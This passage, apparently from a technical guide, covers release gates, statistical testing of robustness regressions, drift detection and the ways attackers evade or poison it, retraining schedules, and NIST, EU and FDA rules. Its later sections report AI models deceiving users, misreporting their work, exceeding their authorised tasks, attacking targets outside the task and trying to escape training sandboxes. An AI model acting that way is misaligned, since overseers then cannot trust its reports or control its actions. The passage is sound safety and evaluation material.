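$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\times2\times0.05\times0.95}{0.02^2}\approx1{,}470$$

attacks per model. With 500 attacks, an equally resistant candidate would pass only about 42% of the time. A candidate that is truly 1 point worse is within the allowance, but it would need about 6,400 attacks per model for an 80% chance of passing.

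Suppose the bank runs 1,470 attacks on each chatbot and the current one fails 59, again about 4%. The possible results then fall into three ranges.

| Candidate's failures | What the result supports |
|---|---|
| 70 or fewer | Any worsening is below 2 points |
| 71 to 109 | The worsening could be above or below 2 points |
| 110 or more | The worsening is above 2 points |

The bank accepts the candidate only in the first range, provided it meets the other conditions. In the middle range, more tests might settle whether to accept it.

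Using the same attacks on both models can reduce the number of tests needed. If the two chatbots' outcomes differ on only 3% of the attacks, about 460 attacks give the same 80% chance of passing. In the original example, where the current chatbot failed 20 attacks and the candidate failed 28, the upper bound on the increase in failure rate would still exceed the limit. It would be about 2.5 percentage points if the candidate failed every attack that the current chatbot failed, and about 3.9 points if they had no failures in common.

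### New failures behind a better average

A candidate can pass the comparison of averages and still fail attacks that the current model resists. Suppose another candidate fails only 15 of the same 500 attacks.

| | Candidate resists | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Current chatbot resists | 470 | 10 |
| Current chatbot fails | 15 | 5 |

The failure rate falls from 4% to 3%, and the upper bound on any increase is about 0.6 points, so the candidate easily passes. But if its ten new failures all let an attacker change the account that receives a customer's salary, the update could do more harm than good.

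*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) studies images that the old model classifies correctly and the new one gets wrong, which it calls "negative flips". The change in the error rate is the share of images that are negative flips minus the share that the old model got wrong and the new one gets right, so a small change can come from many flips in both directions.

Yan and colleagues reduced negative flips by training the new model to agree with the old one, with more weight on the images that the old model had classified correctly. In ordinary distillation, by contrast, the new model also learns to copy the old one's mistakes. Using an ensemble of networks as the old model reduced the flips further without affecting the new model's accuracy. A new model that agrees with the old one on unaltered images may not resist the same attacks, so testers have to count flips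 under attack separately.

Researchers have since extended the idea to language. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) cites work by Xie and colleagues (2021) on measuring and reducing regressions when developers update language-processing models.

A limit of zero new failures would usually be unrealistic. D'Amour and colleagues found that image classifiers that differ only in their random seed disagree on many test images. A language model can produce new failures even when nothing about it has changed. If every attack has an independent 5% chance of success and the same chatbot is tested twice, about 24 of 500 attacks would succeed only in the second test and count as new failures.

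Testers can measure this background rate by running the current model twice and counting the attacks whose outcome changes. They can also repeat each apparent new failure on both models. If an attack succeeds in none of 20 fresh runs on the current model but in 6 of 20 on the candidate, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. These counts must exclude the original run on the candidate because testers picked the attack after seeing it succeed in that run.

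The gate can also include a short list of attacks that every new version must resist, such as those behind past incidents. If even one of these attacks is confirmed to succeed, the version is not released, however well it performs on average. Testers need to add new attacks regularly, because developers who know what is on the list can train against it.

### Choosing among seeds and testing again

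If the bank trains five copies of its classifier and releases the best, it should run the gate on data it didn't use to choose that copy, as it does when choosing a checkpoint. Choosing the best copy is reasonable if the bank releases that exact copy. The other four don't affect customers, but their results show what could happen when the bank next retrains. If a defence varies as much between seeds as RepNoise, a good result from the best copy gives little assurance about the retrained model. The bank's gate therefore tests the chosen copy and sets a limit that every run must meet.

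Five training runs with none below the limit are only modest evidence that the training recipe is reliable, because the true share of bad runs could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. With 20 such runs, the upper bound is about 14%. Developers of large language models often can't afford a second training run. They can still test the finished model repeatedly before accepting it, but they should state that they haven't measured variation between training runs.

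Retesting a model until it passes defeats the purpose of the gate. A candidate whose true worsening equals the allowed limit has about a 5% chance of passing a single test, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. A record of every test lets the decision-maker see how many attempts a model needed to pass.

A developer can plan for a possible second test. For example, the bank could test 500 attacks per chatbot, accept the candidate if it passes, and otherwise add 970 attacks per chatbot and analyse all 1,470 together. Using a 97.5% bound instead of a 95% one at both stages would keep the overall chance of accepting a candidate at the limit below about 5%.

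If developers change the model after a failed test, it becomes a new candidate and needs testing with new attacks, because the developers may have trained it to refuse the 28 prompts that succeeded.

### Trading clean accuracy for robustness

A more robust classifier often makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs, as Bunzel's comparison showed. Whether this loss of accuracy is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur and how much damage they do.

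Suppose classifier A reads 95% of unaltered cheques correctly and 5% of attacked ones, while classifier B reads 87% and 55%. B gives up 8 points without an attack and gains 50 under attack. If $q$ is the share of cheques that attackers have altered, B makes fewer errors overall when

$$50q>8(1-q)$$

which means that $q$ exceeds about 14%. If a mistake on an attacked cheque costs 20 times as much as an ordinary one, B is the better choice once attackers alter more than about 0.8% of cheques.

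The calculation treats $q$ as fixed, but attackers who discover that classifier A is easy to fool will probably send more altered cheques, so a value of $q$ measured before release may be far too low. This is a good reason to set minimums for both robust and clean accuracy instead of relying on a weighted average of the two.

If no classifier meets both limits, the bank could send suspicious cheques to a person and test the whole system against the same limits. Human review changes the system's error rates without changing the classifier. The bank could also keep its current classifier, abandon the project or lower a limit. If it lowers a limit, it should do so before it sees the next candidate's results.

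### Fixed limits and judgement

Fixed limits protect the decision from pressure just before a launch. Without one, a manager who sees an ASR of 8.3% may argue that 9% is acceptable, and would probably have argued for a higher limit if the ASR had been 9.3%. Fixed limits also make decisions about successive versions comparable and let an outside reviewer check whether the developer followed its own rules.

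With a fixed limit, a small change in the score can reverse the decision. A candidate with an upper bound of 1.9 points passes and one with 2.1 fails, although the evidence for them is almost the same. Limits also encourage developers to improve the measured score instead of the model. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) warns that organisations can oversimplify or game their measurements, or overlook differences between affected groups.

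A more serious problem is that rejecting a candidate leaves the current model in use. Suppose criminals have found a way to make the current chatbot reveal account details, and the candidate stops this but exceeds the ASR limit by a tenth of a percentage point. Rejecting the candidate could then expose more customers than accepting it. Someone has to weigh the severity of the attacks, which the overall ASR doesn't measure. Judgement is also the only protection against faults the gate doesn't check for.

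One way to combine fixed conditions with judgement is to let the decision-maker reject a model that meets every condition, but require a written exception to accept one that misses any. The exception should explain why release is safer than waiting, list any added safeguards, and expire on a fixed date. The decision-maker can still judge badly, but others can see the decision and challenge it. If exceptions become routine, the conditions are either wrong or not being enforced.

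### NIST's guidance

NIST's Playbook covers most parts of an acceptance gate. It suggests that organisations:

- define acceptable limits for performance, including the distribution of errors, and what to do if the system exceeds them
- assess and document the system's variance, using methods such as confidence intervals, standard deviations, bootstrapping or cross-validation
- use red teams to test the system under attack and to look for gaps between its claimed and actual performance
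- analyse how much performance varies after an update, and compare this with the variation they expected
- set a maximum level of risk above which they will not deploy the system, or will withdraw it early.

The first four suggestions are in *Measure*, and the last is in NIST's guidance on mapping risks, where NIST calls these decisions "go/no-go" and says they should stay independent of stakeholders' financial or reputational interests. In *Manage*, NIST asks organisations to weigh a system's risks against its benefits, decide whether to proceed with deployment, and document the remaining risks for users and for companies that acquire the system.

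NIST's profile for generative AI is more explicit about thresholds. Its action *GV-1.3-002*, as reproduced on myctrl.tools, calls for organisations to set minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria and review them as part of deployment approval.

None of this guidance gives a limit for robust accuracy, ASR or variation between seeds. NIST says the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", because the acceptable level of risk depends on the use, the organisation and the law. A bank and a video game maker could both follow the guidance and choose very different limits. The Playbook is also voluntary, and NIST says it isn't a checklist to follow in full.

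At the end of August 2026, NIST was still revising the framework and planned to update the Playbook afterwards. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a notice now on NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). The advice on variance and go/no-go decisions may therefore change, although neither subject was named for removal.

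### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, unlike NIST's guidance, is binding. Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring or credit assessment. These systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must include the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions. They must also take measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate.

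Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy, perturbation size, attack success rate or permitted variation between runs. Article 9 comes closest to requiring an acceptance gate, because providers must test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. They choose the thresholds themselves, to suit the system's purpose.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery.

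Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones. Their providers must evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, conduct and document adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. The article has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

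Article 55 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a minimum number of attacks a model must withstand or a maximum attack success rate (ASR). The Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. That threshold helps determine which developers have to test, but it has no bearing on whether a model passes.

### Release decisions in 2026

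On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work to the user.

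The reasons became public mainly through Jain's interview with the Wall Street Journal. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the newspaper's report didn't name. The published accounts give no scores, limits or numbers of tests, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short of the required standard, or whether OpenAI had set that standard before testing.

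The decision also involved a trade-off between persistence and asking permission. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Persistence is useful, but it can also lead a model to continue when it should stop and ask. Averaging scores from tests of both behaviours might have hidden the problem.

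OpenAI had released the earlier GPT-6 Astra that month, although it judged that the model had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability. Mint reports that, with the right tools, the model could find new security vulnerabilities and develop attacks on secure systems without step-by-step human help. Because of this capability, OpenAI limited access to the most powerful cyber functions, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, because the model's behaviour fell short.

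The UK AI Security Institute published more detailed evidence about GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a pre-release version attacked simulated targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, so they did not measure the complete system that customers use. If there were enough runs, the difference between the versions would still be a clear warning.

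OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats the model as having "High" cyber capability as a precaution, because the evidence was incomplete. This resembles the burden of proof in a non-inferiority test, since uncertainty led to stricter safeguards.

The published evidence in all these cases concerned what the models could do or did on their own. The public accounts of the GPT-6.1 Astra decision don't give how often outside attackers could make the model misbehave, or how much its results varied between training runs or repeated tests. Developers may have measured both privately. To outsiders, the decision to shelve the model is evidence that OpenAI was willing to reject it, but not that its gate would have detected a loss of robustness to attack.

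## Deciding when and how to retrain

A model that fails its acceptance gate, or starts to fail after release, doesn't always need retraining. Retraining takes time and can introduce new faults, and some problems have a quicker fix.

### Possible responses

A developer who gets a bad result can respond in seven ways:

- Continue and measure again, if chance could explain the result. A fall of one point in robust accuracy on 1,000 validation images, for example, is within the standard error.
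- Return to an earlier checkpoint, which loses only the training since then.
- Reset the weights to their moving average and continue, as Pan's guard does.
- Clean the training data and retrain from a checkpoint that predates the bad data.
- Change the training attack or the training objective.
- Add an outside safeguard, such as a filter on a chatbot's replies or a person who reviews suspicious cheques.
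- Withdraw the model, or limit who can use it.

Developers often combine these responses. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that an internal model built to work alone for long periods had behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the behavior it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring.

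The quickest response is often temporary. Suppose attackers succeed ten times a day against a chatbot, and retraining and testing a new version would take 14 days. Waiting for the new version would allow 140 successful attacks. A filter that takes one day to install and blocks 80% of these attacks would reduce the total to 36, though it might also block some legitimate customers.

The table matches common signals to a likely cause and a first response. "Experiments" marks links that researchers have tested, and "practice" marks what engineers commonly do or what follows from how a method works.

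| Signal | Likely cause | Evidence for the cause | First response | Evidence for the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust validation accuracy declines slowly | Too many passes over too few images | Experiments | Return to the best checkpoint | Experiments |
| Accuracy under a many-step attack drops suddenly | The one-step training attack has stopped working | Experiments | Reset to the averaged weights if they are still robust, otherwise return to an earlier checkpoint | Experiments on small images |
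| Accuracy is much lower under AutoAttack than under PGD | Gradient masking | Experiments | Reject the checkpoint and change the training attack | Practice |
| One class is much less robust | It resembles other classes | Experiments | Give that class more weight in training | Experiments, with results that vary by dataset |
| The training loss spikes and stays high | A damaged batch or an unstable optimizer | Experiments | Return to an earlier checkpoint and inspect the batch | Experiments, with mixed results |
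| A phrase sets off unwanted behaviour | Poisoned data | Experiments | Limit access, clean the data and retrain | Practice |
| A released model misses more attacks each week | New inputs or a new bypass | Practice | Retrain on recent data | Practice |
| Someone demonstrates a new attack on a released model | A gap in the model or its filters | Practice | Add a filter or limit access | Practice |

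The same signal can have several causes, so the first response should also help identify the cause. For example, if a loss spike returns after the developer restarts from a nearby checkpoint, restarting from an earlier one may avoid it, as it did in the largest K2-Horizon run. When most of the error under attack is statistical bias, extra data or pre-training is more promising than early stopping, which mainly reduces variance.

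### Triggers after release

Retraining on a fixed schedule doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. AI Village, a community of security researchers and data scientists, wrote in *The AI RMF Does not Address Common Needs*, a comment on a draft of NIST's risk framework, that malware detectors need retraining about once a month and spam filters perhaps once a week. Harmless files change slowly, so a malware detector's false alarms stay rare. But the number of malicious files it misses jumps a few months after release, once attackers have found a bypass and the bypass has spread. AVID, which runs a public database of AI vulnerabilities, also complained to NIST that the agency's Playbook left out scheduled retraining.

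A fall in measured performance is a more direct reason to retrain, but measuring it requires correct labels. Suppose a spam filter normally misses 4% of spam, and staff check 500 spam messages a week. If they raise an alarm at 34 misses, chance alone will trigger it in about 0.2% of weeks. In any given week, the alarm has about an 86% chance of catching a rise in the miss rate to 8%, but only about a 5% chance of catching a rise to 5%. Some labels also arrive late. For example, a bank may not learn that a cheque was forged until a customer complains.

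A change in the inputs is quicker to detect because it needs no labels, but it is only indirect evidence of harm. A spam filter may handle a flood of Christmas greetings well, while one altered cheque in 10,000 would hardly change the average input.

One confirmed attack can also justify a response, even if measured performance is normal, because the attacker can repeat it and tell others. Staff should first reproduce the attack on the current version and check whether an existing filter would have stopped it. NIST's Playbook suggests recording time to response and time to repair, and comparing a system's performance before and after deployment.

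### How a drift detector works

Concept drift is a change over time in the distribution of the data a model receives. Most drift detectors look for it by comparing two groups of inputs, called windows:

1. Collect a reference window of earlier inputs and a window of recent ones.
2. Measure how different the two windows are.
3. Shuffle the inputs between the windows many times and measure the difference after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the original one.
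4. Raise an alarm if the p-value is below a threshold θ, then move forward in time and repeat.

With a threshold of θ = 0.01 and one test an hour, a detector would raise a false alarm about once every four days even if nothing changed. Operators can lower θ to reduce false alarms, but an attacker can then change the inputs further before anyone notices.

An attacker can also make changes gradually. Suppose 20% of messages normally contain a link, each window has 1,000 messages, and the detector raises an alarm when the share differs between two windows by more than three standard errors, or about 5.4 percentage points. If the attacker raises the share by one point per window, a detector that compares neighbouring windows will usually miss every step, although the share reaches 30% after ten windows. A detector that compares each window with the original would probably raise the alarm by the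 sixth or seventh.

### Drift that a detector can't find

Some large changes stay hidden however much data the detector collects. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, worked out which ones. Let $f(t)$ be the share of inputs at time $t$ that come from a second source, such as an attacker. With inputs arriving at a steady rate and no sampling error, the detector misses the change exactly when

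$$\frac{1}{|W_1|}\int_{W_1} f(t)\,dt=\frac{1}{|W_2|}\int_{W_2} f(t)\,dt$$

for every pair of windows $W_1$ and $W_2$ that it compares, where $|W|$ is the length of a window. The share can change a lot within a window as long as the averages match. For example, a detector that compares each day with the day before can't find an attack that runs from two to three o'clock every night. The attack has to be present from the start or grow slowly, because its sudden arrival would itself be a change.

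Hinder and colleagues tested this on artificial streams of 1,000 inputs, with a recent window of 100 inputs, and ran each setup 500 times. They recorded the lowest p-value in each run, which should be close to zero because every stream contained drift. The table gives the range of these values for the middle 80% of runs.

| Pattern in the stream | Reference: previous window | Reference: all earlier inputs | Reference: first 100 inputs |
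|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats every 100 inputs | 0.27–0.39 | 0.00 | 0.28–0.63 |
| Varies for 100 inputs, then stays constant | 0.00 | 0.27–0.39 | 0.31–0.59 |
| Varies for 100 inputs, then repeats every 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26–0.49 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, each detector missed at least 90% of runs for the patterns designed to evade it. The results matched the theory across all setups, with one exception.

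Combining detectors helps because a change then goes undetected only if all of them miss it. In theory, at least one of the first two detectors in the table should catch any drift. Both would miss only a pattern that repeats in every window and also becomes constant, and such a pattern must have been constant all along. However, running two detectors produces more false alarms.

Some detectors also miss changes in how features combine, because they test each feature of the data separately. For example, fraudsters might send no more large payments and open no more new accounts than usual, but send all the large payments from new accounts.

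These experiments show that the gaps exist, but they don't measure how easily a criminal could use them. Hinder and colleagues controlled the whole stream, while most attackers control only a small part of the traffic and don't know the window length. The researchers also warn that the hidden patterns may be numerically unstable.

Operators can choose a detector's window length so that it ignores changes they expect. In pressure data from a water network, a detector with one-day windows reacted to weekends, while one with one-week windows mainly found the leak. Every one-week window contained the same weekly pattern, so that pattern no longer caused alarms.

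### Setting off the alarm deliberately

An attacker may want the detector to raise an alarm, especially if an alarm starts retraining automatically. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes an attacker who sends unusual data during a stable period, so that the detector reports drift and the model adapts to the attacker's examples. The attacker can also wait for a real change and add poisoned examples that appear to belong to it, which can misdirect or cancel out the model's adaptation.

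*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) points out that attackers may study the detector before they act. Most detection methods assume that changes in the data are unrelated to the deployed classifier. That assumption is reasonable for seasonal changes in shopping but wrong when an attacker is trying to get past the classifier.

When an alarm goes off, staff should investigate before retraining the model. They can keep the recent data out of training until they know where it came from, and compare the current model's performance on a trusted sample with its performance on the new data. These checks delay the response to real changes, so the system may need a filter or human review in the meantime.

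### Time-to-bypass

AI Village proposed that NIST adopt two measures for models under attack. Time-to-bypass is how long a released model lasts before someone finds a way around it, and response time is how long the developer then takes to act. As an example of a slow response, AI Village said Microsoft and OpenAI took months to respond to a warning that their Codex model recommended insecure code.

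The simplest way to turn time-to-bypass into a retraining schedule is to assume that bypasses arrive at random at a constant rate. If the mean time is $m$ days, the chance of a bypass within $T$ days of retraining is

$$P=1-e^{-T/m}$$

If the mean time to a bypass is 60 days, retraining every 30 days leaves a 39% chance that a bypass occurs before the next retraining. Lowering that chance to 10% requires retraining about every 6 days.

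Frequent retraining helps by closing each bypass sooner, provided the new version closes it. It doesn't make bypasses rarer, because if they occur at a constant rate, a new version is as likely to be bypassed on a given day as an old one. Over 360 days, the chance of at least one bypass is above 99% whether the model is retrained every 30 days or every 6. If nobody notices bypasses between updates, the model is exposed about 21% of the time on the 30-day schedule and 5% on the 6-day schedule. A developer who instead detects and fixes every bypass within two days would reduce this to about 3% without any schedule.

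Adaptive attackers can make the bypass rate rise or fall as a model ages, whereas the formula assumes it is constant. If they need weeks to study each version, the risk is low at first and rises later, so retraining prevents more bypasses than the formula predicts. The delayed jump in missed malware fits this pattern. But attackers also keep what they learned from the previous version, and may bypass the next one within hours. If they know the retraining schedule, they can save an attack that is likely to survive retraining and use it just after an update, when they have the most time before the next one.

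The mean time between bypasses is also hard to estimate. A developer who saw six bypasses in 360 days would estimate a mean of 60 days, but the 95% interval runs from about 28 to 164 days, which puts the chance of a bypass within 30 days between 17% and 66%. Undetected bypasses make the estimate too optimistic.

AI Village argues that techniques for resisting adversarial examples can lower a malware detector's accuracy and shorten the time attackers need to bypass it. It offers no measurements of time-to-bypass, so the claim is weak evidence against adversarial training, but it is a good reason to measure both time-to-bypass and accuracy. A detector that resists tiny perturbations may still be easy to fool with a rewritten program, which attackers are likely to use.

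### Risks of retraining

Retraining on users' feedback lets attackers add to the training data. Spammers, for example, can open accounts and mark their own messages as "not spam". Each round of retraining gives attackers another chance. If 25 poisoned documents got past a developer's filters every month and the developer kept all the old data, the collection would contain 250 after ten months. That number was enough for a simple backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, though they didn't test poison that arrives gradually. Developers can limit how much any one account contributes and give less weight to new accounts.

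A retrained model can also forget old defences. A malware detector trained only on last month's files may stop recognising a trick that criminals abandoned a year ago, so they can use it again. The usual precaution is to keep old attacks in the training data and hold out separate examples of them for testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes regression tests that check whether the company's safeguards still cover every jailbreak found in earlier rounds of testing.

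Adapting a language model for a new purpose can unintentionally make it less safe. That may be why the medical models in Cantini and colleagues' tests tended to be less safe than general-purpose ones, though the two groups may also have differed in other ways. A developer can isolate the effect of fine-tuning by running the same attacks on the model immediately before and after fine-tuning, with the same judge and number of attempts.

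New failures can appear in behaviour the developer wasn't trying to change, such as the increased deception in GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI hopes to run further reinforcement learning from the same base model, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. That would mean returning to an earlier checkpoint, which keeps the general abilities and discards the training that followed. The next version could still develop the same fault if the cause lies in the later training recipe or the base model.

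Retraining may also teach a model to resist only the attacks it was trained on, and Pan's FGSM networks are an extreme example. Suppose a chatbot fails 30% of known attacks and 30% of newly written ones, and after retraining it fails 2% and 27%. The developer has fixed the known examples but very little of the underlying weakness. To measure this, testers can train on attacks collected up to June and test on those collected from July onwards. A random split would put near-copies of the same attack in both sets and make the retrained model look better than it is.

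OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the time, OpenAI was also running a new round of red-teaming with its latest automated attackers, which is a more relevant test of whether the improvement extends to new attacks.

Because of these risks, a retrained model has to pass the same acceptance gate as any other candidate, and the developer should keep the old version ready in case the new one fails after release.

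### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers agree on the rules for retraining in advance, through predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the agency published guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024 and a final version on 18 August 2025.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the manufacturer's application to sell the device. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each one.

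The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that manufacturers must follow an authorised plan exactly, including its steps for data, training, testing and cybersecurity. They need a new submission for any change the plan doesn't cover or that can't meet the plan's methods or acceptance criteria. The guidance itself isn't binding.

A manufacturer of software that finds tumours in scans might plan to retrain it twice a year on images from new scanners. The plan could require the same training method each time, no loss of accuracy on a fixed set of old scans, and a minimum accuracy on the new ones. If a retrained version missed more tumours in the old scans, the manufacturer couldn't release it under the plan, even if its average accuracy across old and new scans had improved.

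A plan that sets the retraining method in advance can make an unexpected attack harder to deal with, because the plan may not include the best fix. A manufacturer could reduce this problem by adding likely security updates and the tests they would have to pass, but it can't list a remedy for an attack nobody has thought of.

### OpenAI's paused training runs

OpenAI paused training more than once in 2026 because of how its models behaved or what they might be able to do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release because its agents had attacked Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical cyber capability. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards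 and gather more evidence of aligned behaviour. Under a new rule, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is a false alarm. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. It paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. A company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after that pause began. By then OpenAI had fixed weaknesses that its own AI agents had found while trying to escape. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before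 continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before each stage of development, and said that frontier training ran without live internet access. The August and September documents give no numerical threshold for resuming, so outsiders can't check whether the company met one. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified the company's fixes.
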